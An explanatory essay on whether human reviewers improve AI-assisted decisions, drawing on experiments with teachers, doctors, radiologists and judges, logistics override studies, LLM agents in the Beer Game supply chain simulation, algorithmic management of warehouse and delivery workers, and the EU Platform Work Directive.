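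Researchers can test most of these claims with evidence from existing systems. They can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Inquiries can establish how long an agency took to repay people it had wronged, and court rulings show who had to pay. It is harder to test whether organisations can take back work they have delegated to AI, because a company that withdraws one system shows only that it could do so while its other systems, its suppliers and its competitors carried on as before.

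## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Whether reviewers catch errors is the easiest of these disputes to test, because researchers can give people wrong outputs and see how they respond. They have done this with doctors, teachers, recruiters and bankers, and one team randomised whether a judge saw a risk score in real bail cases. The professionals often accepted wrong outputs, but they also gave good advice too little weight. Either habit can lead to avoidable mistakes in an organisation.

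### When checking adds mistakes

A reviewer can correct a wrong output or spoil a correct one, so the effect of review depends on three shares:

- e, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides

The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − d) is the mistakes that the reviewer missed, and (1 − e)f is the mistakes that she added.

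Suppose a benefit office's system recommends refusing 1,000 claims, and 5% of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong refusals (20 of 50) but also override 4% of the correct ones (38 of 950). The office ends up with 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without review. These reviewers don't look careless, because they leave 96% of the correct refusals alone.

Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives the condition:

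d/f > (1 − e)/e

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to fix more errors than they introduce. The required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate, which makes it harder for reviewers to improve the results.

| System's error rate | Required ratio of d to f | Highest tolerable f if d is 40% |
|---|---|---|
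| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if she works exactly as before.

An organisation can apply this test without knowing any of the three shares. The condition holds whenever more than half of the overrides are right, which experts could check by re-examining a sample. In the example, only 20 of 58 overrides were right.

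The formula assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces a right decision, which is true of a yes-or-no choice but not of the amount of a payment, for example. It also counts every mistake equally. If wrongly refusing one claimant is as bad as wrongly paying three, correcting 20 refusals does as much good as preventing 60 wrong payments. That outweighs the reviewers' 38 mistaken payments, so the review is worthwhile.

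### Rare errors, time and workload

Rare errors also give reviewers little practice. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 a day will see about one mistake a week. Agreeing with the system is right in the other 99 cases, so she may well stop looking closely.

Time pressure probably has a similar effect. A reviewer with 200 cases to check in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Agreeing may take one click, but overriding usually means finding evidence and writing a justification, so a reviewer who is falling behind has a good reason to agree.

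Managers may also overestimate how much time an AI system saves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, timed radiologists as they read chest X-rays. The radiologists took 2.79 minutes per patient on average, and showing them an AI system's predictions made them about 4% slower. They had to read the X-ray and also think about the predictions.

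If a reviewer accepts everything, d and f are both zero and the system's error rate stays the same. The organisation still pays her wages, and having her there gives it the false reassurance that Green warned about.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias lowers d, because reviewers who trust a system too much let its mistakes through. Unwarranted distrust raises f, because reviewers reject outputs they should have accepted. Researchers call this distrust algorithm aversion. They call it automation neglect when people give a system's output too little weight relative to their own information.

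Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is unlikely to solve the problem, because sceptical reviewers override more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Suppose the benefit office does this, and its reviewers now catch 60% of the wrong refusals but also override 8% of the correct ones. They miss 20 mistakes and add 76, so the error rate rises from 6.8% to 9.6%. Reviewers have to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, which is much harder than changing how much they trust the system.

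### Wrong outputs that professionals accepted

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they attributed it to a person or to AI. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

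The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating. When the original score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if the score was labelled as coming from an AI system rather than a person. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

The work and the score were the same, so the label must have caused the difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomised the labels but not the beliefs.

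Monash Business School reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. A benefit office might therefore not catch more mistakes by choosing its most technically confident staff as reviewers. Harsh errors are the ones that hurt claimants, so the experiment gives some support to DWP's policy of not telling staff which requests its model flagged.

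Doctors can miss a system's errors even when they see the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

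In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label, so the drug's correct rating was 50 out of 100 for each label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% |
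| **Working drug:** average rating | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% |
| **Useless drug:** average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices may have kept them from noticing the mistake. Suppose a doctor gives the useless drug to 24 of the 30 patients with the "highly sensitive" label, and 17 recover. The drug seems to work. Only the six patients she didn't treat could show her otherwise, since about four of them recover too, but so few patients are easy to overlook. A fraud investigator who checks only the claims a model flags has the same problem, because he never learns how much fraud there is among the others.

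The results show that feedback on each case may not be enough for experts to discover that a classification is worthless, but the experiments were artificial. The physicians had no medical history or test results, and they weren't told whether the AI system had been validated. No comparison group received labels from a person, so the results don't show that doctors trust AI more than a colleague.

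### Whether reviewers stop discrimination

A system can be accurate on average and still discriminate. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human reviewers would prevent such discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The recruiters hired people for an arithmetic task, and the bankers lent money to people who could decide how much to return. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

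Of the participants, 460 decided alone and 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received advice from a generic model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite a warning, participants with the generic model were no less likely to follow its advice than those with the fair model. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic model discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

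However, participants often did not follow the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A discriminatory model can evidently change who gets hired even if reviewers ignore much of its advice.

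The payment scheme may help explain why the reviewers didn't resist. It rewarded them for choosing applicants who performed well, not for treating applicants fairly. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system. An employer that relies on reviewers to prevent discrimination should at least tell them that preventing it is their job.

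### Good advice that professionals wasted

In the radiology study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw the X-rays either alone or with the AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the system's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the system was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

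Agarwal and colleagues attribute this result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were based on the same X-ray the radiologists were reading.

A hypothetical case shows why it is a mistake to treat the AI's prediction and the reviewer's own judgment as independent. A radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a certain condition. She sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 60%. The AI system also gives 60%, based only on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so she should stay at 60%. But if she counts it as new evidence, she multiplies her odds of 1.5 by another 1.5 and arrives at 69%.

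A radiologist who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, so the advice can't make her decisions worse on average. But if she counts the same evidence twice, she can overshoot the right answer, which explains how people can distrust a system and still be misled by it.

Danish family doctors made a similar combination of mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 of them written cases of possible urinary tract infection. After an initial judgement, each doctor received a further result, described either as an AI prediction or as a common dipstick test. Both were equally accurate, but doctors changed their beliefs 41% less after the AI prediction, and about a third largely ignored it. When doctors saw the AI prediction alongside another result that added no new information, they counted the same evidence twice. They also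 prescribed more antibiotics when they had the AI prediction.

These doctors distrusted AI, while the Greek teachers deferred to it, possibly because the doctors were comparing it with a familiar test and the teachers with an unknown colleague. An organisation can't assume that its own reviewers will trust AI too much or too little, so it has to test them.

### What a judge did with risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation did not show what judges would do if they saw a risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), using 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history. The tool recommended either cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money with the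 court, or release without a deposit.

As in the New York study, the researchers couldn't see how everyone would have behaved if released, but randomisation let them measure the change in mistakes. Suppose each group contains 100 people who would commit no new crime if released. The judge releases 80 of them when she doesn't see the recommendations and 75 when she does, so unnecessary bail decisions rise from 20 to 25. Nobody can observe how many such people are in each group, but randomisation makes the number about the same in both, so five fewer safe releases imply five more unnecessary bail decisions.

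The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often when she saw its recommendations, but her decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, whether or not she saw its recommendations.

This is evidence for human review, since the judge protected some people from an overly harsh tool, but also against buying the tool, because she did about as well without it. The result doesn't contradict the New York simulation, which used a machine-learning model and a different outcome (failing to appear in court). A better model might have helped the judge, or she might have ignored it. The Wisconsin data are interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present their analysis as an illustration of their method.

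### Finding errors in documents

Reviewers can also use AI to look for errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, and others used ChatGPT as they wished. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

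| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

People who could read the material and direct the work clearly added a lot. But teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some participants may have shifted responsibility to the AI, although they didn't test this directly.

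The teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the 37% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The drop in major errors found may be more lasting if it came from how people divide their attention, but a better assistant might find the errors its users miss. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because each group had only about 35 teams.

Earlier research also gives little reason to assume that a person and an AI system will do better together. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. This is roughly what one would expect, because someone who is worse than the system at a task will find it hard to be right in most of the cases where she overrides it. Brodeur and colleagues,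 summarising the literature, also call the results mixed and dependent on the task.

### What helps reviewers find mistakes

Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. In the radiology study, the AI system used only the X-ray. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers, whereas giving them the AI predictions did not improve their estimates on average. A benefit office should therefore expect a reviewer who can phone the claimant to catch more mistakes than one who only rereads the fields that the model has already used.

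A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the system's output. This should make it harder for the output to influence her, and it gives the organisation a record of where the two differ. But she still has to work out how to combine them. The Danish doctors gave their own judgement first and still misused the AI prediction. The reviewer also has to assess every case in full, so the organisation saves much less time than it hoped.

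Instead, a formula could combine the AI system's prediction with the radiologist's judgement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the result of combining them optimally, using judgements from radiologists who had seen the clinical history but not the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.88 and the AI system alone 0.85. But radiologists might answer differently if they knew a formula would adjust their answers, and the study didn't test this.

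Organisations can also send reviewers only the cases where the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose the benefit office reviews only the 100 refusals with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 30 of the 50 mistakes. With d still at 40% and f at 4%, reviewers correct 12 mistakes and introduce about 3 new ones. The final error rate is 4.1%, compared with 5% without review and 6.8% when they checked everything. They also have ten times as long for each case, which might help them find more mistakes.

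The radiology results support a version of this approach. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless training can correct how radiologists use it. In the Wisconsin study, the best rule was to show the judge a recommendation only for people with several high risk scores, but this would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point or so.

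Selective referral works only if the system assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong. A model built to predict the wrong outcome, as the health algorithm was when it predicted cost, can assign high confidence to a wrong result for a patient. The office would therefore still need to check a random sample of the other 900 refusals, much as DWP includes random control cases among its referrals.

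None of this will help reviewers who can't act on what they find, like the Australian aged-care assessors. Reviewers also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no such feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiments with physicians suggest that this feedback should include cases where the reviewer did the opposite of what the system advised.

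The evidence that explanations help reviewers catch mistakes is weak, although they are a popular remedy. In the hiring and lending experiment, both models came with explanations of how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Participants with the generic model could see that it gave men a higher grade for being men, but they still followed it as often as participants with the fair model followed theirs. Revealing a bias is therefore not enough to make reviewers correct it. The experiment can't show whether participants would have done worse without explanations, because everyone who had a model also had explanations. As Green noted, explanations can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

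Telling reviewers how a system works in general also has limits. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI system used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples and tested their understanding before the experiment began. The radiologists still treated its predictions as evidence independent of their own reading. Explanations would probably help more if they gave reviewers something to check. For instance, a caseworker who learns that the model relied on an income figure from last March can ask the claimant for a recent payslip.

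## Automated decisions in warehouses, supply chains and delivery work

Much of the evidence on human reviewers comes from artificial cases, such as invented patients or job applicants. Logistics companies can study human review using real stock and orders, because they make so many decisions and see the results within days. They have therefore produced some of the best evidence on when staff should depart from a program's output. They also use programs to manage people, and mistakes that affect people are harder to correct than mistakes with stock.

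### What companies let warehouse agents do

In November 2026 a logistics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Mecalux published a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. The trade publication MHL News reports that 57% of companies expected AI to "make or execute" over a quarter of their warehouses' operating decisions on its own by 2028. Mecalux sells warehouse systems and software, so it benefits if customers think automation is coming quickly. The laboratory isn't disinterested either. *Advancing Data-Driven Warehouse Operations* (MIT CTL, 2026) describes the laboratory's ongoing research collaboration with Mecalux.

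The survey measured how many companies expect to pass the 25% mark, not what share of all warehouse decisions AI will make. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reports the figure correctly, but its headline suggests a forecast for warehouses as a whole. The phrase "make or execute" also covers a robot that carries out a plan a manager has approved.

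The questions about current practice are more informative, because they separate kinds of decision. Respondents described what their AI agents may do without human approval:

| Action without human approval | Share of agentic use cases |
|---|---|
| Moving inventory | 51% |
| Correcting data | 42% |
| Making commitments to customers | 22% |
| Making financial decisions | 12% |

Companies seem to give agents the most freedom where mistakes are easiest to undo. Staff can move a misplaced pallet back, but reversing a payment or changing a promised delivery date involves someone outside the company. The percentages don't show how often companies refuse permission, because some agents, such as those that plan shifts, may have no reason to move inventory. The most common form of oversight was a person "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in.

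The survey's adoption figures are harder to believe. Of the organisations surveyed, 56% said they had deployed agentic AI on a large scale or fully integrated it, but Gartner estimated that only 5% of enterprises using supply chain software had adopted agent features in 2025. A year's growth may explain some of the gap, and companies keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. Respondents may also have counted ordinary software as agents.

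In May, Gartner (2026) warned of "agent washing", vendors' habit of relabelling conventional automation as agentic. A vendor could, for example, add a chat window to a fixed reordering rule and call the result an agent. By Gartner's definition, autonomous planning software must generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human involvement. Most products instead interpret questions, make recommendations and hold conversations, which makes them more pleasant to use but doesn't fundamentally change how the company decides.

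Gartner sells advice on choosing such software, but its warning is more credible because it tempers expectations raised by its own forecasts, such as its prediction that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without people by 2031. It recommends agents for frequent, well-defined tasks where errors have minor consequences, such as forecasting demand for products with stable sales. It advises against using them before 2027 for negotiations between companies or for ethical judgements. Claims about robots are similarly exaggerated. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester says that most physical automation in factories and logistics isn't autonomous, because a person controls it remotely or it follows detailed programmed instructions.

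Evidence that the agents work is also thin. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81% of agentic use cases, but had measured and documented significant gains in only 36%. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Companies that actively enforced AI governance rules were twice as likely to report documented gains from agents (46% against 23%), even after the researchers allowed for region, industry and budget. But companies that enforce such rules probably keep better records, so they would document more gains even if their agents performed no better.

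### When staff knew better than the program

Most companies let staff override software because staff may know something that the data don't show. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at a car spare parts retailer, where merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. The overrides did better for products whose sales were still growing than for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that a popular car model will soon need it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows.

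In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues studied a more common kind of override, in which planners adjust computer-generated demand forecasts. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply chain companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners also did much worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, which suggests they were too optimistic about sales.

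A planner can adjust a forecast in the right direction and still make it less accurate. If the computer forecasts sales of 100 crates and the planner raises this to 130, the change reduces the error only if the shop sells more than 115, the midpoint. If it sells 110, the planner was right that the forecast was too low, but has doubled the error from 10 crates to 20.

The difference between large and small adjustments probably reflects the planners' reasons for making them. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to run a half-price promotion will make a large change. A lot of small changes, such as 100 to 103, are more likely reactions to a hunch or to last week's sales, which the computer has already counted. A company could therefore ask planners to give a reason for every adjustment and discourage small ones. Making fewer small changes would also save planners time.

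In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Jiankun Sun and colleagues studied warehouse packers at the Chinese company Alibaba. A program told packers which box to use and how to arrange the items, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers distinguished two reasons. Sometimes packers had information the program lacked and found a better solution, as they might if a coat folded smaller than its recorded size. At other times the instructions were too awkward to follow, perhaps because the items fitted only in one exact arrangement, and the packer used a larger box.

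Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the program's instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment on real orders, this reduced the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. A company can therefore learn what is wrong with its program even from overrides that slow the work. If it forbade overrides, it would lose this information, and its packers would struggle to fill boxes as tightly as the program calculates they can.

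Giving local staff control over prices has had similarly mixed results. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a study of a car lender that raised its profits by about 10% by letting local salespeople negotiate. Salespeople meet customers and can judge how badly each one wants the car. By contrast, *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain whose local managers waited two months before using their new authority over prices, then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

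Local knowledge seems to help when it is specific and missing from the data, such as knowing about a promotion, a new product or a customer's mood. Letting staff override the program costs money when they react to information it already has, or when they have a general leaning, such as optimism about sales. A company can tell these cases apart only if it records overrides and compares them with what happened, which logistics companies can usually do within weeks.

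### How errors grow along a supply chain

A logistics decision that looks harmless in one warehouse can cause problems for other companies, because a company's orders are the demand its suppliers must meet. The best-known example is the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than customer demand. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance of orders by the variance of demand, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio above 1 means the company amplifies changes in demand.

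In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), Frank Chen and colleagues calculated how large the effect must be under simple assumptions. In their model, a shop orders once a week and waits L weeks (the lead time) for each delivery. It forecasts weekly demand by averaging demand over the last p weeks, and keeps enough stock, including goods on the way, to cover L weeks of forecast demand.

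Each order then has two parts. The first replaces what customers bought in the latest week. The second adjusts the stock to the new forecast. When the latest week enters the average, an old week drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between the two divided by p. The shop needs L weeks of stock, so it multiplies this change by L:

order = latest week + (L/p) × (latest week − dropped week)

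Collecting terms gives:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest week − (L/p) × dropped week

If demand in each week is independent of demand in other weeks, the variance of the order is the sum of the squared multipliers times the variance of demand. The ratio is therefore:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of two weeks and a four-week average, this comes to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Chen and colleagues' result is a lower bound, because a shop that also keeps recalculating its safety stock adds further variation.

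For example, a shop that normally sells 100 crates a week might sell 140 one week. This raises its four-week average by 10, so it orders 160 crates: 140 to replace what it sold and 20 to cover two weeks of higher forecast demand. Four weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders only 80. Its orders to the supplier range from 80 to 160, although customers never bought fewer than 100 crates or more than 140.

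Either halving the lead time to one week or doubling the averaging period to eight weeks would reduce the ratio to about 1.6. Shortening the lead time usually costs money, whereas averaging over a longer period is free but makes the shop slower to notice real changes in demand.

The effect compounds if a wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, making its own orders vary about 7.4 times as much as customer demand. If the wholesaler can see the shop's sales and bases its orders on those instead, the figure falls to 5. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment with people in which sharing inventory information along a supply chain also reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it.

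Each order in this example follows from a sensible forecast, so a reviewer who approved orders one at a time would find nothing to correct. To see the problem, someone has to compare the company's orders with its customers' purchases over several months, and preferably with what its suppliers are ordering. Human review of individual orders is therefore a poor safeguard, and letting an agent move or reorder stock without approval is riskier than it looks.

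### Language models that run a supply chain

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents built on language models run a whole simulated supply chain. They used the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide weekly how much to order or produce. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and the players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time.

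The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping customer demand the same, and compared the agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier research found that students and experienced managers get similar results. With no special preparation, agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students, and those using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. With spending limits, shared information and better instructions, agents reduced costs by up to 80%.

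The average hides large differences between runs:

| Model, without special preparation | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between about 5,900 and 6,900 (the two percentages don't quite agree). GPT-5 mini's worst run was much more expensive than a typical student team's, even though the model was cheaper on average. Qwen's worst run cost less than half as much as a typical team's. A company that could survive an occasional bad month might accept either model, but one that a bad month could bankrupt should give more weight to the third column than the second.

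Long and colleagues call one cause of this unreliability the "agent bullwhip". They measure it by comparing orders for the same week across runs with identical demand, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect is measured within one run, by comparing orders with demand. The retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, but the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew as the weeks passed, because one unusual order changed everyone's stock and therefore the next decision.

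Averaging several independent human judgements reduces noise, but the runs remained about as unreliable when each agent generated 10 or even 100 answers and used the most common one. The researchers attribute this to the agents' method of ordering, which overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods already on the way. A bad method alone would give the same bad orders every time, so some randomness must have remained after the vote, and the supply chain then magnified it.

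Two other remedies worked better. Capping an agent's orders at a fixed budget reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that external limits of this kind let people control AI without perfecting it. Further training that rewarded a model for reducing the whole chain's costs improved reliability most, but it requires cost data from every stage, and a factory may not want to show a retailer its costs.

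Giving agents more information had mixed effects. Telling them customer demand each week reduced costs for every model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels, which usually helps people, often worsened the agents' bullwhip effect. A company therefore can't assume that an agent needs the same information as the planner it replaces.

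Another Beer Game experiment, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), reports that language-model agents placed short-sighted orders and produced a bullwhip effect, as people do, but made more stable decisions than people. The agents worked within fixed rules, which may have made them steadier. The models Long and colleagues tested are also small or no longer new, and today's best ones may order more consistently. But a game with four players and one product leaves out most of what makes real supply chains difficult, including failing suppliers and rivals competing for the same lorries.

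### Software that assigns, paces and dismisses workers

Swings in orders also affect workers. A warehouse that ships 160 crates one week and only 80 in a week the following month needs overtime in the first week and may send staff home in the second. Software increasingly decides who gets that work, how fast they must do it and whether they keep their jobs, a practice researchers call algorithmic management.

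The MIT and Mecalux survey offers little evidence about how AI affects warehouse work. In 56% of organisations, respondents said AI had mainly moved employees to higher-value tasks, while 11% reported fewer staff and 9% more. A year earlier, Mecalux (2025) announced that over half of the organisations in its previous survey had grown their workforce after adopting AI. The questions probably differed, because such a large change in one year is hard to believe. Neither survey was designed to measure working conditions for pickers whose scanners time every item.

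Amazon is the best-documented case in warehousing. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019) that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The company said supervisors could override the system. The value of this human review depends on how often supervisors looked into the reasons for a worker's low rate and whether they had targets of their own to meet.

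A fast pace of work may also injure people. A US Senate committee's majority staff, led by Bernie Sanders, reported in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked pace to injuries. Amazon disputed the findings and said a later review had found the internal study flawed. The injury comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to software, since Amazon's warehouses may also differ in layout, robots and record-keeping.

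On delivery platforms, an app typically offers each job, sets its price and records how the worker performs. *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports on interviews with platform workers in the United States and a dozen other countries. The workers described spending 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders, and some said that bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept unsafe jobs. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection, also cites a French survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, which found that they worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

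These findings are serious, but they don't separate the algorithm's effect from the rest of the job. Couriers might earn as little if a human dispatcher handed out the same jobs at the same rates. A German study cited by Human Rights Watch found nearly one traffic accident per rider a year on average, but about five in a rider's first year. Inexperience may explain much of that difference, and riders who crash often may also leave. To isolate the software's effect, a platform would have to change how it assigns or scores jobs for a random group of riders and compare their earnings and accidents with those of other riders. Platforms have little reason to publish such an experiment.

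Unpaid waiting shows how an algorithm can harm workers even when its calculations are correct. If a neighbourhood has 20 orders an hour and a platform pays couriers €4 for each, 10 couriers earn an average of €8 an hour. If the platform attracts four more couriers, customers get their food faster and the platform still pays €80 an hour in total, but each courier's average falls to about €5.70. A program that minimises delivery times and the platform's costs will treat the couriers' waiting time as free. If the platform had to pay for that time, minimising its costs would favour keeping fewer couriers waiting.

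### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates the employment status of platform workers and the software that manages them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can generally claim a minimum wage, which could affect pay for waiting time, depending on whether national law counts waiting as work.

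The rules on oversight apply to self-employed workers too. Platforms must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee and override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or punish these staff for overriding a decision. Without this protection, an employee may be afraid to disagree with a system that her managers chose. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

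Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Human Rights Watch describes this as a ban on firing by algorithm, but software may still recommend the dismissal. The rule doesn't specify how long the person must spend on a case or what evidence they must examine, so a platform could try to comply by having one employee approve hundreds of recommendations a day. The duty to provide enough competent staff gives a regulator some grounds to object to this. Judges in Amsterdam have already considered how much human involvement is enough, in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola.

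A platform might also cut off a courier's income without closing her account, by sending her no jobs. In EUobserver's *EU gig-workers still exploited, despite landmark laws*, the Spanish labour law professor Miguel Rodriguez-Piñero Royo says that couriers who organised protests could suddenly stop receiving deliveries. Courts will have to decide whether this counts as harm equivalent to closing an account. If it doesn't, an algorithm could withhold work without a person's approval.

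Under the directive, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent similar decisions.

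The platform has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, but it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it. If a courier asks for a review ten days after the decision, the platform could reply on time but ten days after the deadline for correction.

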